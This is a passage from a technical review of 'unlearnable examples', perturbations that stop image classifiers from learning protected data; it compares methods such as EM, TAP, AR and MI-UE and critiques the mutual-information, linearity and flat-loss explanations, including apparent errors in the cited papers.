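| AR | 0.5622 | 17.41% |
| MI-UE | 0.4969 | 9.95% |

Every effective perturbation lowered the estimated mutual information more than random noise did, and MI-UE, the paper's own method, lowered it most. The reported rank correlation between the fall in the estimate and the loss of accuracy was 0.78. Both the estimate and accuracy fell less in shallower networks.

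The estimates are meaningful only relative to each other. With clean data, $Z$ and $Z'$ are identical, so their true mutual information has no upper limit, but the estimate is only 0.7122 because two random directions capture mostly different aspects of the same features.

The estimate is also above zero for unrelated quantities, because the histogram has 10,000 cells and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images to fill them. If the estimate uses all 5,000 images and the numbers are roughly normally distributed, two unrelated quantities would score close to 0.5. MI-UE may therefore have removed nearly all the mutual information this estimate can detect. Three other estimators gave different values but the same general trend, so the trend is probably not an artefact of the histogram.

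The drop in estimated mutual information poorly predicts the drop in accuracy. Random noise lowers the estimate by 0.0375 and accuracy by 0.34 points. EM lowers the estimate by 0.0722, about twice as much, but lowers accuracy by 70.28 points.

Under adversarial training, EM lowers the estimate by 0.0731 but lowers accuracy by only 0.53 points. Random noise lowers the estimate by 0.0524, more than it does under standard training, so some of EM's effect may be a response to noise of any kind. Subtracting the random-noise figure leaves a fall of 0.0347 for EM under standard training and 0.0207 under adversarial training. The remaining fall is therefore two fifths smaller under adversarial training, while the loss of accuracy almost disappears.

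### What the estimate leaves out

Measuring within each class removes the information that classification needs most. A network that has fitted its training set can tell the label $Y$ from the perturbed features. In that case,

$$I(Z,Z')=I(Z,Y)+I(Z,Z'\mid Y).$$

$I(Z,Y)$ is how much information the clean features give about the label, which is at most $\ln 10\approx2.30$ for ten equally common classes. $I(Z,Z'\mid Y)$ is the information that the clean and perturbed features share within a class. For example, a dog's clean features may help predict how its perturbed features differ from those of other dogs. Zhu and colleagues keep only the within-class term in their derivation, and they estimate that same term.

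The within-class term can stay high even when accuracy falls sharply. Suppose a perturbation adds the same vector to the features of every dog image, moving them to where cat features would normally be. The perturbed features can still be predicted exactly from the clean ones, but a last layer fitted to the perturbed features would misclassify clean dog images.

It can also fall to zero without harming classification. For example, a network could give all dogs, clean or perturbed, the same features apart from a little unrelated variation. One dog's clean features would then not help predict its perturbed features beyond the fact that it is a dog, yet the network would classify every dog correctly.

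Zhu and colleagues do offer a theorem that connects mutual information to accuracy. Under assumptions that include normally distributed clean features within each class, it bounds the network's expected error on clean data, $R_{\text{clean}}$:

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{perturbed}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}.$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and the last term measures how far apart the clean and perturbed features are. Lower mutual information raises this upper limit on the error, but the error itself need not rise. For ten classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, and an error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit constrains the error rate only if the mutual information is above about 2.

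### The theorem about spread within a class

Mutual information is hard to minimise directly, so Zhu and colleagues look for something easier that would lower it. Their main theorem concerns the spread of the perturbed features within each class:

$$I(Z,Z')\le\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\,\mathbb E_Y\log\det\Sigma_Y+H(Z'\mid Z)+\mathbb E_Y C_Y\sqrt\epsilon.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance matrix of the perturbed features in class $Y$. Its determinant is small when the features are tightly clustered. The conditional entropy $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the perturbed features once the clean ones are known. The last term allows for features that are not quite normally distributed. The paper concludes that tighter clusters mean less mutual information.

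The sign of the conditional entropy is wrong. The proof in the paper's appendix starts from the within-class identity

$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb E_Y\,H(Z'\mid Y)-H(Z'\mid Z),$$

and replaces $H(Z'\mid Y)$ with the entropy of a normal distribution, which produces the terms with $2\pi e$ and $\Sigma_Y$. Nothing in the proof turns the minus into a plus. For a discrete quantity the change would only make the bound looser, because entropy could not be negative. For continuous features it can be negative, and the printed inequality can fail. If $Z'=Z$, for example, the mutual information is infinite, while $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is minus infinity, and so is the printed bound.

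Zhu and colleagues treat $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as constant once the perturbation method and training algorithm are fixed, which would leave only $\Sigma_Y$ to change. But fixing both also fixes $\Sigma_Y$. Designing a new method means changing the perturbations, which can change either term.

With the correct sign, the two terms can cancel. Take a single feature and let $Z'=aZ+N$, where $N$ is independent noise. If $Z$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and $N$ has variance $s^2$, and both are normally distributed, then

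$$I(Z,Z')=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{s^2}\right).$$

Halving every perturbed feature halves both $a$ and $s$. The cluster becomes tighter, but the mutual information stays the same because the conditional entropy falls by the same amount as the spread term. Tighter clusters lower the mutual information only if the part of each feature that comes from the clean image shrinks relative to the rest, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

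### How MI-UE works

MI-UE starts from the idea of tight clusters. Like EM, it alternates between training a surrogate on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations. The surrogate minimises the usual classification loss, but the perturbations minimise a different one. For image $j$ in a batch, with perturbed features $z'_j$, it is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j}e^{z'_j\cdot z'_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}e^{z'_j\cdot z'_k/\tau}}\right)+\zeta\log\Big(1+\sum_k\|z'_j-z'_k\|_2\Big).$$

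The fraction is small when an image's features point in the same direction as those of its own class and away from those of other classes. The constant $\tau=0.1$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar features. The other term penalises distance between features, with a weight of $\zeta=0.1$. Generating the perturbations for CIFAR-10 takes about 3.6 hours. They still reduce ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.49% when the budget is halved to 4/255.

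This loss does not include clean features. MI-UE makes perturbed images of the same class look alike to the surrogate and images of different classes look different, which is also a good way to create a marker for each class. A linear classifier can sort the perturbations alone by class with 99.89% accuracy, and the perturbed images with 99.91%. The method's success is therefore as consistent with the shortcut account as with the mutual-information account that motivated it.

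Removing one term at a time supports the same conclusion. ResNet-18's accuracy is 10.09% without the distance term, close to the full method's 9.95%, but 51.65% with only the distance term. Distance is the more literal measure of spread, but Zhu and colleagues expected it to be less effective because normalisation layers rescale features. As printed, the distance term also pulls different classes together, so it may be a poor test of the theorem.

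In a more direct experiment, Zhu and colleagues added an estimate of the mutual information between clean and perturbed features to the loss of existing methods. They trained a small extra network to make the estimate, and adjusted the perturbations to reduce it as well. For EM, the sliced estimate of mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. For TAP, the estimate fell from 0.5871 to 0.5183 and accuracy fell from 11.21% to 10.01%.

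This is the best evidence that mutual information matters, because the experiment lowered it by design. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mutual information from that of reliance on a marker. If a marker dominates the features of a perturbed image, those features depend less on the picture and so share less with the features of the clean copy. Lowering mutual information could therefore make data unlearnable by producing stronger markers. For methods such as AR, whose perturbations determine the label on almost any picture, low mutual information seems to be another way of describing reliance on a marker.

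### Do networks become more linear?

Liu and colleagues designed PIL to make a network learn a linear link between perturbation and label. They then proposed that other perturbations work in a similar way, by pushing a deep network towards behaving like a linear model, which is too simple to learn what objects look like.

They test this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack on a trained network that changes a test image in a single step:

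$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the correct class leads another by $w\cdot x$ in a linear model, this step reduces the lead by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, the most that any change within the same limit can achieve. In a curved function, the slope at the starting point is a less reliable guide to values further away. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2014, argued that it works on deep networks because they are close to linear around each image. Liu and colleagues therefore take a larger loss of accuracy under FGSM as a sign of more linear behaviour.

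The test uses ResNet-18 networks trained on mixtures of clean and perturbed images, because a network trained only on perturbed images is already so inaccurate that an attack can't lower its accuracy much. A control network is trained only on the clean part of the mixture. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with half the images perturbed and an attack size of 1/255.

| Perturbation | Mixture, no attack | Control, no attack | Mixture, attacked | Control, attacked | Extra points lost |
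|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 89.45 | 88.59 | 49.18 | 61.69 | 13.37 |
| REM | 89.03 | 81.87 | 47.01 | 57.33 | 17.48 |
| TAP | 89.79 | 88.12 | 41.16 | 64.93 | 25.44 |
| LSP | 88.74 | 87.99 | 50.91 | 64.42 | 14.26 |
| NTGA | 89.61 | 85.92 | 48.98 | 62.80 | 17.50 |
| SEP | 90.01 | 88.92 | 51.25 | 59.76 | 9.60 |
| AR | 90.62 | 88.92 | 36.31 | 59.76 | 25.15 |
| PIL | 89.73 | 87.69 | 45.33 | 59.69 | 16.40 |

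All eight mixtures made the network more fragile. Stronger attacks also caused extra drops in accuracy for all eight, but at 8/255 the extra drops for TAP and SEP were small and came almost entirely from a higher starting accuracy.

The pattern is less regular when only a small share of the images is perturbed. With 10% of the images perturbed by SEP, the mixture network lost 21.74 points at 1/255, while its control lost 29.72. With 20% perturbed, the mixture networks for SEP, LSP and AR all lost slightly less than their controls.

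The table also shows that every mixture network classified clean images at least as well as its control before the attack. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because if these networks had become more linear, that had not stopped them from learning. Linear behaviour could still be harmful when all the data is perturbed, but the test doesn't cover that case.

### Fragility without linearity

An FGSM attack succeeds when its step changes the class scores enough to eliminate the correct class's lead. A network can therefore become more fragile because those leads are smaller or because its scores change faster with the input, even if its curvature stays the same.

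Liu and colleagues separately measured the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of a network's outputs with respect to every pixel. Its singular values give the network's sensitivity along different directions. On clean test images, the largest and smallest average singular values were 69.03 and 0.334 for a network trained on clean data, and 72.76 and 0.799 for one trained on PIL data. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher values as greater sensitivity. The values can't show whether a network is more linear, because doubling its outputs would double every singular value without changing how linear it is. A linear model has the same Jacobian for every image, so a better test of linearity would be how much the Jacobian varies between images.

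Another possible test would compare FGSM with an attack that takes many small steps and recalculates the slope each time. The extra steps gain nothing against a linear model, so if perturbed data makes networks more linear, the advantage of the multi-step attack should shrink.

The shortcut explanation also predicts that networks trained on unlearnable data are fragile. They have learned that faint patterns determine the label, so an attacker can change their answer by adding a faint pattern. TAP would have this effect if networks learn real but easily altered features from it, and AR would if they learn its rule for neighbouring pixels. These two methods had the largest extra losses at 1/255.

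AR shows most clearly that fragility and linearity differ. If an AR pattern and its negative are equally likely within a class, a network has to give both the same label. A linear function can't do this from the pattern alone, because negating the pattern negates its contribution to every score. A network that uses AR patterns to assign labels must therefore respond to them nonlinearly, yet AR produced some of the strongest supposed evidence of linear behaviour.

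The network could still be close to linear in a small neighbourhood of each image. But the hypothesis requires a limit on what the network can represent as a whole, and local linearity doesn't impose one, because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces and can have a great many of them.

Liu and colleagues also found that, after training on perturbed data, images of the same class change the weights in more similar directions. The average cosine similarity between the loss gradients of two clean images in a class was 0.10 to 0.20 for a network trained on clean data and 0.27 to 0.73 for networks trained on perturbed data. They interpret this as a loss of diversity in what the network has learned. But these networks misclassify most clean images, and when a network makes the same large error on many images of a class, the gradients for those images are bound to be similar.

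### Linear models do better than deep ones

Unlearnable data seems to do more than turn deep networks into linear models, because the networks do worse than linear models trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured 39.13% test accuracy with clean data and 32.09% with EM data. ResNet-18 trained on the same EM data reached 24.17%. The gap was much larger with MI-UE data, where the linear classifier reached 36.60% and ResNet-18 reached 9.95%.

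So limited capacity cannot explain the failure. A linear model has even less capacity and still learns something about the photographs.

The comparison doesn't rule out a narrower version of the hypothesis. Random cropping and mirroring stop a linear classifier from detecting many patterns that a convolutional network can still detect. The convolutional network might respond to these patterns almost linearly and use nothing else in the image, which would make it less accurate than a linear classifier that can't detect them. But the damage would then come from the network's reliance on those patterns, whether or not its response to them was linear.

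An experiment on PIL supports this reading. When perturbations were generated with only the part of PIL's loss that makes them predict the label, ResNet-18 reached 13.12% test accuracy with the usual cropping and mirroring. With only the part that suppresses linear evidence in the photograph, it reached 90.71%. A linearly readable marker is therefore enough to make the data unlearnable, while suppressing the photograph's linear evidence does almost nothing by itself.

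### Flat loss

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* looks at how the loss responds to changes in the weights. If the weights lie in a flat region, a training step hardly changes the loss, and the paper argues that the network then learns little from the data.

To measure flatness, the paper defines Sharpness-Aware Learnability (SAL). For the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer, with all other layers held fixed, it is the largest change in training loss that a small change $v$ can cause:

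$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l,\epsilon,t)=\max_{\|v\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal L(\theta_l+v;\mathcal D_{\text{tr}})-\mathcal L(\theta_l;\mathcal D_{\text{tr}})\big|.$$

Here $t$ is the number of passes through the training data $\mathcal D_{\text{tr}}$. The experiments use $\epsilon=0.05$ and ten steps to search for the worst $v$.

The Unlearnable Distance (UD) combines these values into one score for a dataset. After each pass, a clustering algorithm divides the SAL values of a network trained on clean data into a high group and a low group. The midpoint between the two group averages, averaged over all passes, is the threshold above which a set of weights counts as "learnable". UD is the average number of learnable sets of weights in the network trained on perturbed data, divided by the number in a network of the same design trained on clean data. A value near 0 means the loss is flat almost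 everywhere, and a value near 1 means it is about as steep as with clean data.

For ResNet-18, the benchmark gave these test accuracies and UD scores:

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 UD | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 UD | ImageNet subset accuracy | ImageNet subset UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 26.52% | 0.187 | 12.34% | 0.111 | 1.20% | 0.011 |
| OPS | 11.98% | 0.157 | 10.09% | 0.009 | 3.30% | 1.430 |
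| DeepConfuse | 18.51% | 0.301 | 54.66% | 0.996 | 5.00% | 1.828 |
| LSP | 10.23% | 0.343 | 2.15% | 0.373 | 4.40% | 1.796 |
| REM | 30.26% | 0.464 | 20.32% | 1.000 | 4.90% | 1.280 |
| TAP | 29.85% | 1.639 | 33.75% | 1.213 | 1.20% | 2.269 |

On CIFAR-10, five of the six methods fit the explanation. TAP doesn't, because its loss is steeper than with clean data. The paper argues that TAP images are adversarial examples rather than true unlearnable data, since the network keeps learning from them but learns the wrong things.

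The distinction has a real basis, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that features learned from TAP data improve throughout training, which would be unlikely if the loss were flat. But if every method with low accuracy and a high UD is classed as something other than unlearnable data, no method can contradict the claim that unlearnable data flattens the loss. On the ImageNet subset, the same rule would exclude every method except EM, although all six reduce accuracy to 5% or less. EM and TAP have identical accuracies there, but their UD scores are at opposite ends of the range. The paper concludes that test accuracy isn't a direct measure of unlearnability, but that doesn't explain why test accuracy is low.

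### Why the loss would be flat

The argument from flatness conflicts with how networks train on EM and OPS data. Their training loss falls quickly to almost zero instead of staying on a plateau.

Once a network has learned a marker and become confident, we would expect its loss to be flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect it. The gradient shrinks here just as it does in the logistic-regression calculation, so flatness and gradient starvation are closely related descriptions.

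A network trained on clean data also reaches a low training loss, but more slowly. UD averages over all of training, so the score may mostly reflect how soon the network fits its data. Comparing networks at equal training loss would show whether perturbed data flattens the loss in any other way.

The results for defences also fit poorly with UD, which should rise when a defence makes the data useful again. EM's UD fell from 0.187 to 0.120 with adversarial training and to 0.127 with UEraser, the training method that favours harmful distortions. In other studies, both defences restore most of the accuracy on EM data. Cutout barely helps accuracy on EM data but raised its UD to 0.470. The paper gives no accuracies for its own defended networks, so the defences may have worked less well there.

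The paper's comparison between architectures appears to contain an error. The paper reports that a vision transformer reverses the usual pattern, with a UD of 1.573 for EM and 0.584 for TAP. By the paper's definition, UD is a network's count divided by the count for a clean-trained network of the same design, which is 1.15 for the transformer. The EM score uses this divisor, but the TAP score divides the transformer's count of 1.94 by 3.32, the count for a clean-trained ResNet-18. Dividing by 1.15 instead raises the TAP score to 1.69, and the same correction raises the OPS score from 0.818 to 2.36.

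With these corrections the reversal disappears, and all three perturbations leave the transformer's loss steeper than clean data does. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' tests, EM reduces a vision transformer's accuracy from 90.92% to 27.35%. For ResNet-50, the same correction raises the UD for OPS from 0.340 to 1.64. Low UD therefore seems typical of a few combinations of network and dataset, most of which involve ResNet-18 and small images.

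### EM, TAP and AR compared

The three measurements disagree about which perturbations have the strongest effect. The figures below come from the CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18.

| Perturbation | Fall in estimated mutual information | Extra points lost under FGSM at 1/255 | Unlearnable Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.0722 | 13.37 | 0.187 |
| TAP | 0.1251 | 25.44 | 1.639 |
| AR | 0.1500 | 25.15 | – |

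EM counts as a success under all three accounts, but its ranking varies widely between them. It lowers mutual information less than any other effective method that Zhu and colleagues tested, and only SEP adds less fragility. Measured by UD, however, it is one of the strongest methods.

The three measures give conflicting results for TAP. Mutual information and fragility place it among the most effective perturbations, while UD doesn't class it as unlearnable. Only UD reflects the earlier finding that networks keep learning useful features from TAP images but attach the wrong labels to them. The mutual information estimate can't detect this because it doesn't measure how much the clean features reveal about the class.

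AR and TAP look similar in mutual information and fragility, but networks use them in nearly opposite ways. When Liu and colleagues moved the perturbations to other images, AR almost always determined the predicted label, while TAP hardly ever did. UD might distinguish them. If learning a marker leads to a flat loss, AR should have a low UD, as OPS does on CIFAR-10. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* tests AR on several tasks at once but doesn't report its UD.

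## Can anyone predict which perturbations will work?

An explanation can fit every published method and still not help anyone choose the next one. A harder test is to compute a property of perturbations that no network has trained on yet, use it to rank them by predicted damage, and only then train the networks.

### Perturbations that networks learn quickly

The most direct attempt at a forecast uses the first few passes of training. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) made 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10: nine with adversarial noise, two with EM noise and 14 with a random pattern for each class. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 100 passes and compared when the training loss first dropped below 0.5 with the network's highest clean test accuracy during training. The sooner the loss fell, the lower this peak accuracy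 tended to be, although they report no correlation coefficient.

Gradient starvation would produce this result, because a network that fits the perturbations early has less time to learn from the pictures. Measurements by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. After one pass, the loss gradients for clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity of −0.117 for EM and 0.205 for LSP, so those networks already responded very differently to the two kinds of image. For TAP the similarity was still 1.000. In the learning-speed study, the peak was 33.77% for sample-wise EM and 57.30% for TAP.

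Part of the link between speed and peak accuracy may be trivial. If a network can't use a perturbation, it has to learn from the photographs, so its loss falls at the ordinary pace and its test accuracy is high. Several of the 25 perturbations were nearly harmless, and they would produce some correlation even if speed and peak accuracy were unrelated among the effective ones. The two measurements also overlap in time. The TAP network peaked at about the eighth pass, and nearly 85% of the networks had reached the loss threshold by the tenth. Still, training for ten passes takes a tenth of the computation of training for a hundred.

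Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried to design patterns that networks would learn quickly. They built class-wise noise from local patches and from smooth, low-frequency patterns, because convolutional networks respond readily to both. The patches worked well, and patterns of 4 and 16 uniform blocks had the lowest peak accuracy of all 25 versions, at about 24.5%. The seven low-frequency designs were much weaker, with final accuracies between 29.12% and 48.59%. All of these patterns are linearly separable, so separability would not have predicted the difference.

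A single uniform colour per class left final accuracy at 74.79%, probably because at least two classes had the same colour and the network needed the pictures to tell them apart. Each of the three colour channels took one of two values, which allows only eight colours for ten classes.

### Peak or final accuracy

Eight of the 25 versions ended with accuracy below 15%, but their peak accuracies ranged from 24.51% to 70.20%. Across all 25, the rank correlation between peak and final accuracy is only 0.53. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue for judging perturbations by peak accuracy, because people often keep whichever version of a network does best on held-out images, even if they don't suspect that anyone has altered the data.

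This requires clean held-out images. Accuracy on held-out images from the same perturbed collection keeps rising as the network learns the perturbation, so selecting a version by that accuracy would favour one that does badly on clean photographs. A few hundred clean images would be enough to find a large peak, since an accuracy of 57% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about two points.

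Later work supports the concern about final accuracy but shows that peak accuracy also depends on training settings. When Zhu, Yu and Gao varied the learning rate, smaller rates combined with early stopping raised the peak for every method they tested, to above 60% for class-wise random noise and AR. A peak measured at one learning rate may therefore understate the accuracy someone could get from the data.

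Which patterns work best, judged by peak accuracy, may also depend on the training set-up. In their paper on AR, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that class-wise random noise failed under Cutout, CutMix and Mixup (which blends pairs of images). Yet in tests by Liu and colleagues, LSP, which also uses blocks, held accuracy to 21–27% under the same three augmentations. LSP varies its pattern from image to image, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

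### Stronger attacks

A predictor that needed no training on the perturbed data would take less compute. Transferability is an obvious candidate for adversarial noise. It is how often the noise makes networks other than the surrogate misclassify images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained four different networks on clean CIFAR-10 and counted how many of the perturbed training images each one misclassified. They then compared the average count with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on those images. "Momentum" in the table means that each step of the attack keeps some of the direction of the previous steps.

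| Adversarial noise | Images misclassified | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, 10 steps | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| TAP, 100 steps | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| TAP, 250 steps | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 33.63% | 71.18% | 25.27% |
| Momentum, 100 steps | 41.46% | 69.05% | 14.58% |
| Momentum, 250 steps | 38.12% | 70.20% | 12.36% |
| Recolouring | 59.64% | 87.09% | 86.93% |
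| Recolouring and warping | 84.52% | 83.82% | 83.37% |
| Recolouring, warping and pixel noise | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |

They conclude that stronger, more transferable attacks do not make more effective perturbations. Their most striking example is the attack in the last row, which fools other networks as often as 250-step TAP but leaves final accuracy at 80%. Going from 100 to 250 steps of TAP also raised the peak.

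But the conclusion depends heavily on the three recolouring attacks, which don't stay within the 8/255 limit. Among the other six, the rank correlation between transferability and damage is 0.94, whether damage means low peak accuracy or low final accuracy. Across all nine, the correlation with low final accuracy drops to 0.10. The six are only two attacks with three step counts each, so the sample is small. Even so, transferability may be a reasonable guide to damage within one family of attacks, though a poor one between families.

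This limit makes sense because transferability measures whether an image fools a network already trained on clean data. Misleading a new network trained on the perturbed images requires a change that images of the same class share and that the network can learn to associate with the label.

### One method, several scores

Forecasts also need a stable outcome to aim at. The accuracies below are all for ResNet-18 trained on fully perturbed CIFAR-10.

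| Study | Clean | NTGA | LSP | TAP | Passes | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 94.69 | 33.29 | 13.54 | 6.25 | 100 | – |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | 94.37 | 40.78 | 25.75 | 7.96 | 60 | 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 91.45 | 30.22 | 23.92 | 19.11 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.45 | 23.11 | – | 11.21 | 200 | 0.5 |
| *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* | 94.11 | – | 10.23 | 29.85 | 100 | 0.1 |

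The size of the test set can't explain these differences, since chance would rarely move a score by more than a point. Even the order of the methods changes. TAP does more damage than LSP in three of the studies and far less in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*

For NTGA, accuracy falls as training gets longer, from 40.78% after 60 passes to about 30% to 33% after 100 and 23.11% after 200. The network may rely increasingly on the perturbation, but the training settings also differed. The learning rate was five times higher in the longest run, and weight decay was five times stronger in the 60-pass run than in Liu and colleagues' run. The perturbations may have differed too, because Zhu and colleagues used a version computed from fully connected networks, while Liu and colleagues used files from NTGA's creators. Augmentation probably matters less here, because leaving out cropping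 and mirroring only lowered accuracy from 30.22% to 27.60%.

LSP did much more damage in the tests by Yu and colleagues than in the 2023 study. Both scaled the patterns to the same length, so the patterns' strength does not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues used weaker patterns, which still did slightly more damage than those in the 2023 study. Perhaps full-strength patterns need more than 60 passes to have their full effect, and weaker ones do less damage even after 100. LSP also draws its patterns at random, so two studies that follow the same recipe will test different perturbations.

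This kind of problem predates most of these methods. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that other attacks on training data were highly sensitive to the testing set-up, and they developed standard benchmarks to make comparisons fairer.

Researchers who study unlearnable data also disagree about what counts as success. Liu and colleagues note that some papers aim for the accuracy of random guessing and others for the lowest accuracy possible. If random guessing gives 10%, an accuracy of 9.95% is nearly perfect by the first standard but worse than 6.25% by the second. Anyone predicting which perturbations will work best therefore has to specify the standard.

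### The mutual-information ranking again

The reported rank correlation of 0.78 between lost accuracy and reduced mutual information may overstate how well mutual information can rank methods, because the ten conditions it covers include random noise and MI-UE, the paper's own method. The table below ranks the eight earlier methods, with 1 for the largest fall. SEM is another method designed to withstand adversarial training, and TUE uses a surrogate trained without labels.

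| Method | Accuracy lost (points) | Rank | Fall in mutual information | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 83.24 | 1 | 0.1251 | 3 |
| TUE | 83.20 | 2 | 0.1028 | 5 |
| GUE | 82.41 | 3 | 0.1227 | 4 |
| SEM | 79.67 | 4 | 0.1375 | 2 |
| AR | 77.04 | 5 | 0.1500 | 1 |
| REM | 71.51 | 6 | 0.0832 | 7 |
| NTGA | 71.34 | 7 | 0.0996 | 6 |
| EM | 70.28 | 8 | 0.0722 | 8 |

The formula for the rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between each method's two ranks:

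$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $\sum d_i^2=36$, so $\rho=1-216/504\approx0.57$. Random noise is last and MI-UE is first in both rankings, so adding them leaves the sum at 36 but increases the denominator from 504 to 990, which raises the correlation to 0.78.

With eight methods, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A relationship may still exist, since a sample of eight could easily miss a moderate correlation. The ranking is also fragile. TAP and TUE differ by 0.04 points of accuracy, while the differences between papers are hundreds of times larger, and swapping the two methods would lower the correlation to 0.52.

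Random noise belongs in a test of whether mutual information separates effective perturbations from harmless ones. But one harmless example is too few to show that mutual information separates the two groups, and it provides no evidence about how to rank the effective methods.

### Measurements that come too late

Zhu and colleagues estimate mutual information from the features of a network already trained on the perturbed data, when anyone can measure its accuracy directly. Fragility under FGSM and Unlearnable Distance also require a trained network, and Unlearnable Distance requires measurements after every training pass as well. These measures can be used to diagnose what happened to a network, but they can't replace the training run.

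The table compares the proposed measures on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. A positive correlation means the measure ranks the methods in the direction its theory predicts.

| Measure | What it requires | Methods compared | Rank correlation with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability of perturbations | The perturbations | 9 | 0.03 |
| Separability of whole images | The perturbed images | 9 | 0.28 |
| Transferability | Networks trained on clean data | 9 | 0.10 |
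| Learning speed | A few passes on perturbed data | 25 | Not reported |
| Mutual information | A network trained on perturbed data | 8 | 0.57 |
| Extra accuracy lost under FGSM at 1/255 | Networks trained on half-perturbed data and on its clean half | 8 | −0.12 |
| Unlearnable Distance | Full training runs on clean and perturbed data | 6 | 0.54 |

Measures available before training on perturbed data rank methods poorly, except for transferability within the two closely related attacks. Measures available only after training aren't reliable either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, SEP did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 8.94%, but caused the smallest extra loss under FGSM. For Unlearnable Distance, the correlation is 0.66 on CIFAR-100 but only about 0.12 on the ImageNet subset.

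A measurement on one trained network could still serve as a forecast if it predicted the result on a different network. Zhu and colleagues report accuracies that allow a rough check. The ranking of the eight earlier methods on ResNet-18 has a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on ResNet-50, but only 0.24 with their ranking on a vision transformer. The correlation is −0.40 for a two-layer fully connected network, so the methods that do the most damage to ResNet-18 tend to do less damage to that network.

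Mutual information measured on ResNet-18 is hardly a better predictor for the vision transformer, with a correlation of 0.29. A ranking of perturbations may therefore apply only to a particular kind of network.

### Theories as recipes

The best evidence that researchers can predict which perturbations will work is that they have used rival theories to design new methods, and the methods worked. Linear separability led to LSP, which reduced accuracy to 13.54% in its original test. The idea of making networks more linear led to PIL (12.77%), and the idea of reducing mutual information led to MI-UE (9.95%). Raising the estimated Bayes error was less effective (28.12%), although *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports that accuracy also fell by an average of 68 points on other architectures.

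These results suggest that each theory is useful for making unlearnable data, even if it is wrong about the cause. Someone who follows it has a good chance of succeeding.

These successes don't show which theory is right. A success supports one theory over its rivals only if the rivals made it less likely, and each of these successes also fits at least one rival: MI-UE's perturbations are almost perfectly linearly separable, LSP makes networks more fragile under FGSM, and strong markers such as those of LSP and PIL should lower mutual information.

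Success is also too common to be strong evidence for the theory behind a method. Perturbations work whether they lower a surrogate's loss or raise it, and four random blocks of colour per class reduce ResNet-18's test accuracy to 11.45%. A new method that gives each class a consistent signal will often work, whatever theory inspired it.

The recipes also include choices that don't follow from the theories. LSP failed without its patches, and MI-UE's distance term was weak on its own. Such failures are informative, but researchers probably publish them less often than successes.

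The three scores are also too close to justify choosing the theory whose method has the lowest one. They lie within four points of each other, while published results for LSP alone span more than 15. Each paper's main comparison also leaves out at least one of the other two methods.

A more useful test would focus on perturbations for which the theories make different predictions, starting with the random patterns from the learning-speed study. Almost any class-wise pattern is perfectly separable, but final accuracies with these patterns range from 11.45% to 48.59%, excluding the single-colour version. If mutual information measured after two or three passes predicted the order of these accuracies, it would account for differences that separability does not.

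### A guarantee for some networks

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) tries to offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a forecast. It derives an upper limit on clean test accuracy, called certified $(q,\eta)$-Learnability, that holds with high probability for classifiers whose weights lie in a particular region of weight space. The data's owner doesn't need to know which training method someone will use. The paper also introduces perturbations that lower the limit.

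The owner still can't know whether someone else's network will end up in that region. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* found that a pretrained network with frozen early layers can still learn from perturbed images, and such a network could easily lie outside the region. The guarantee would then not apply, even if the limit were correct for every network inside the region.
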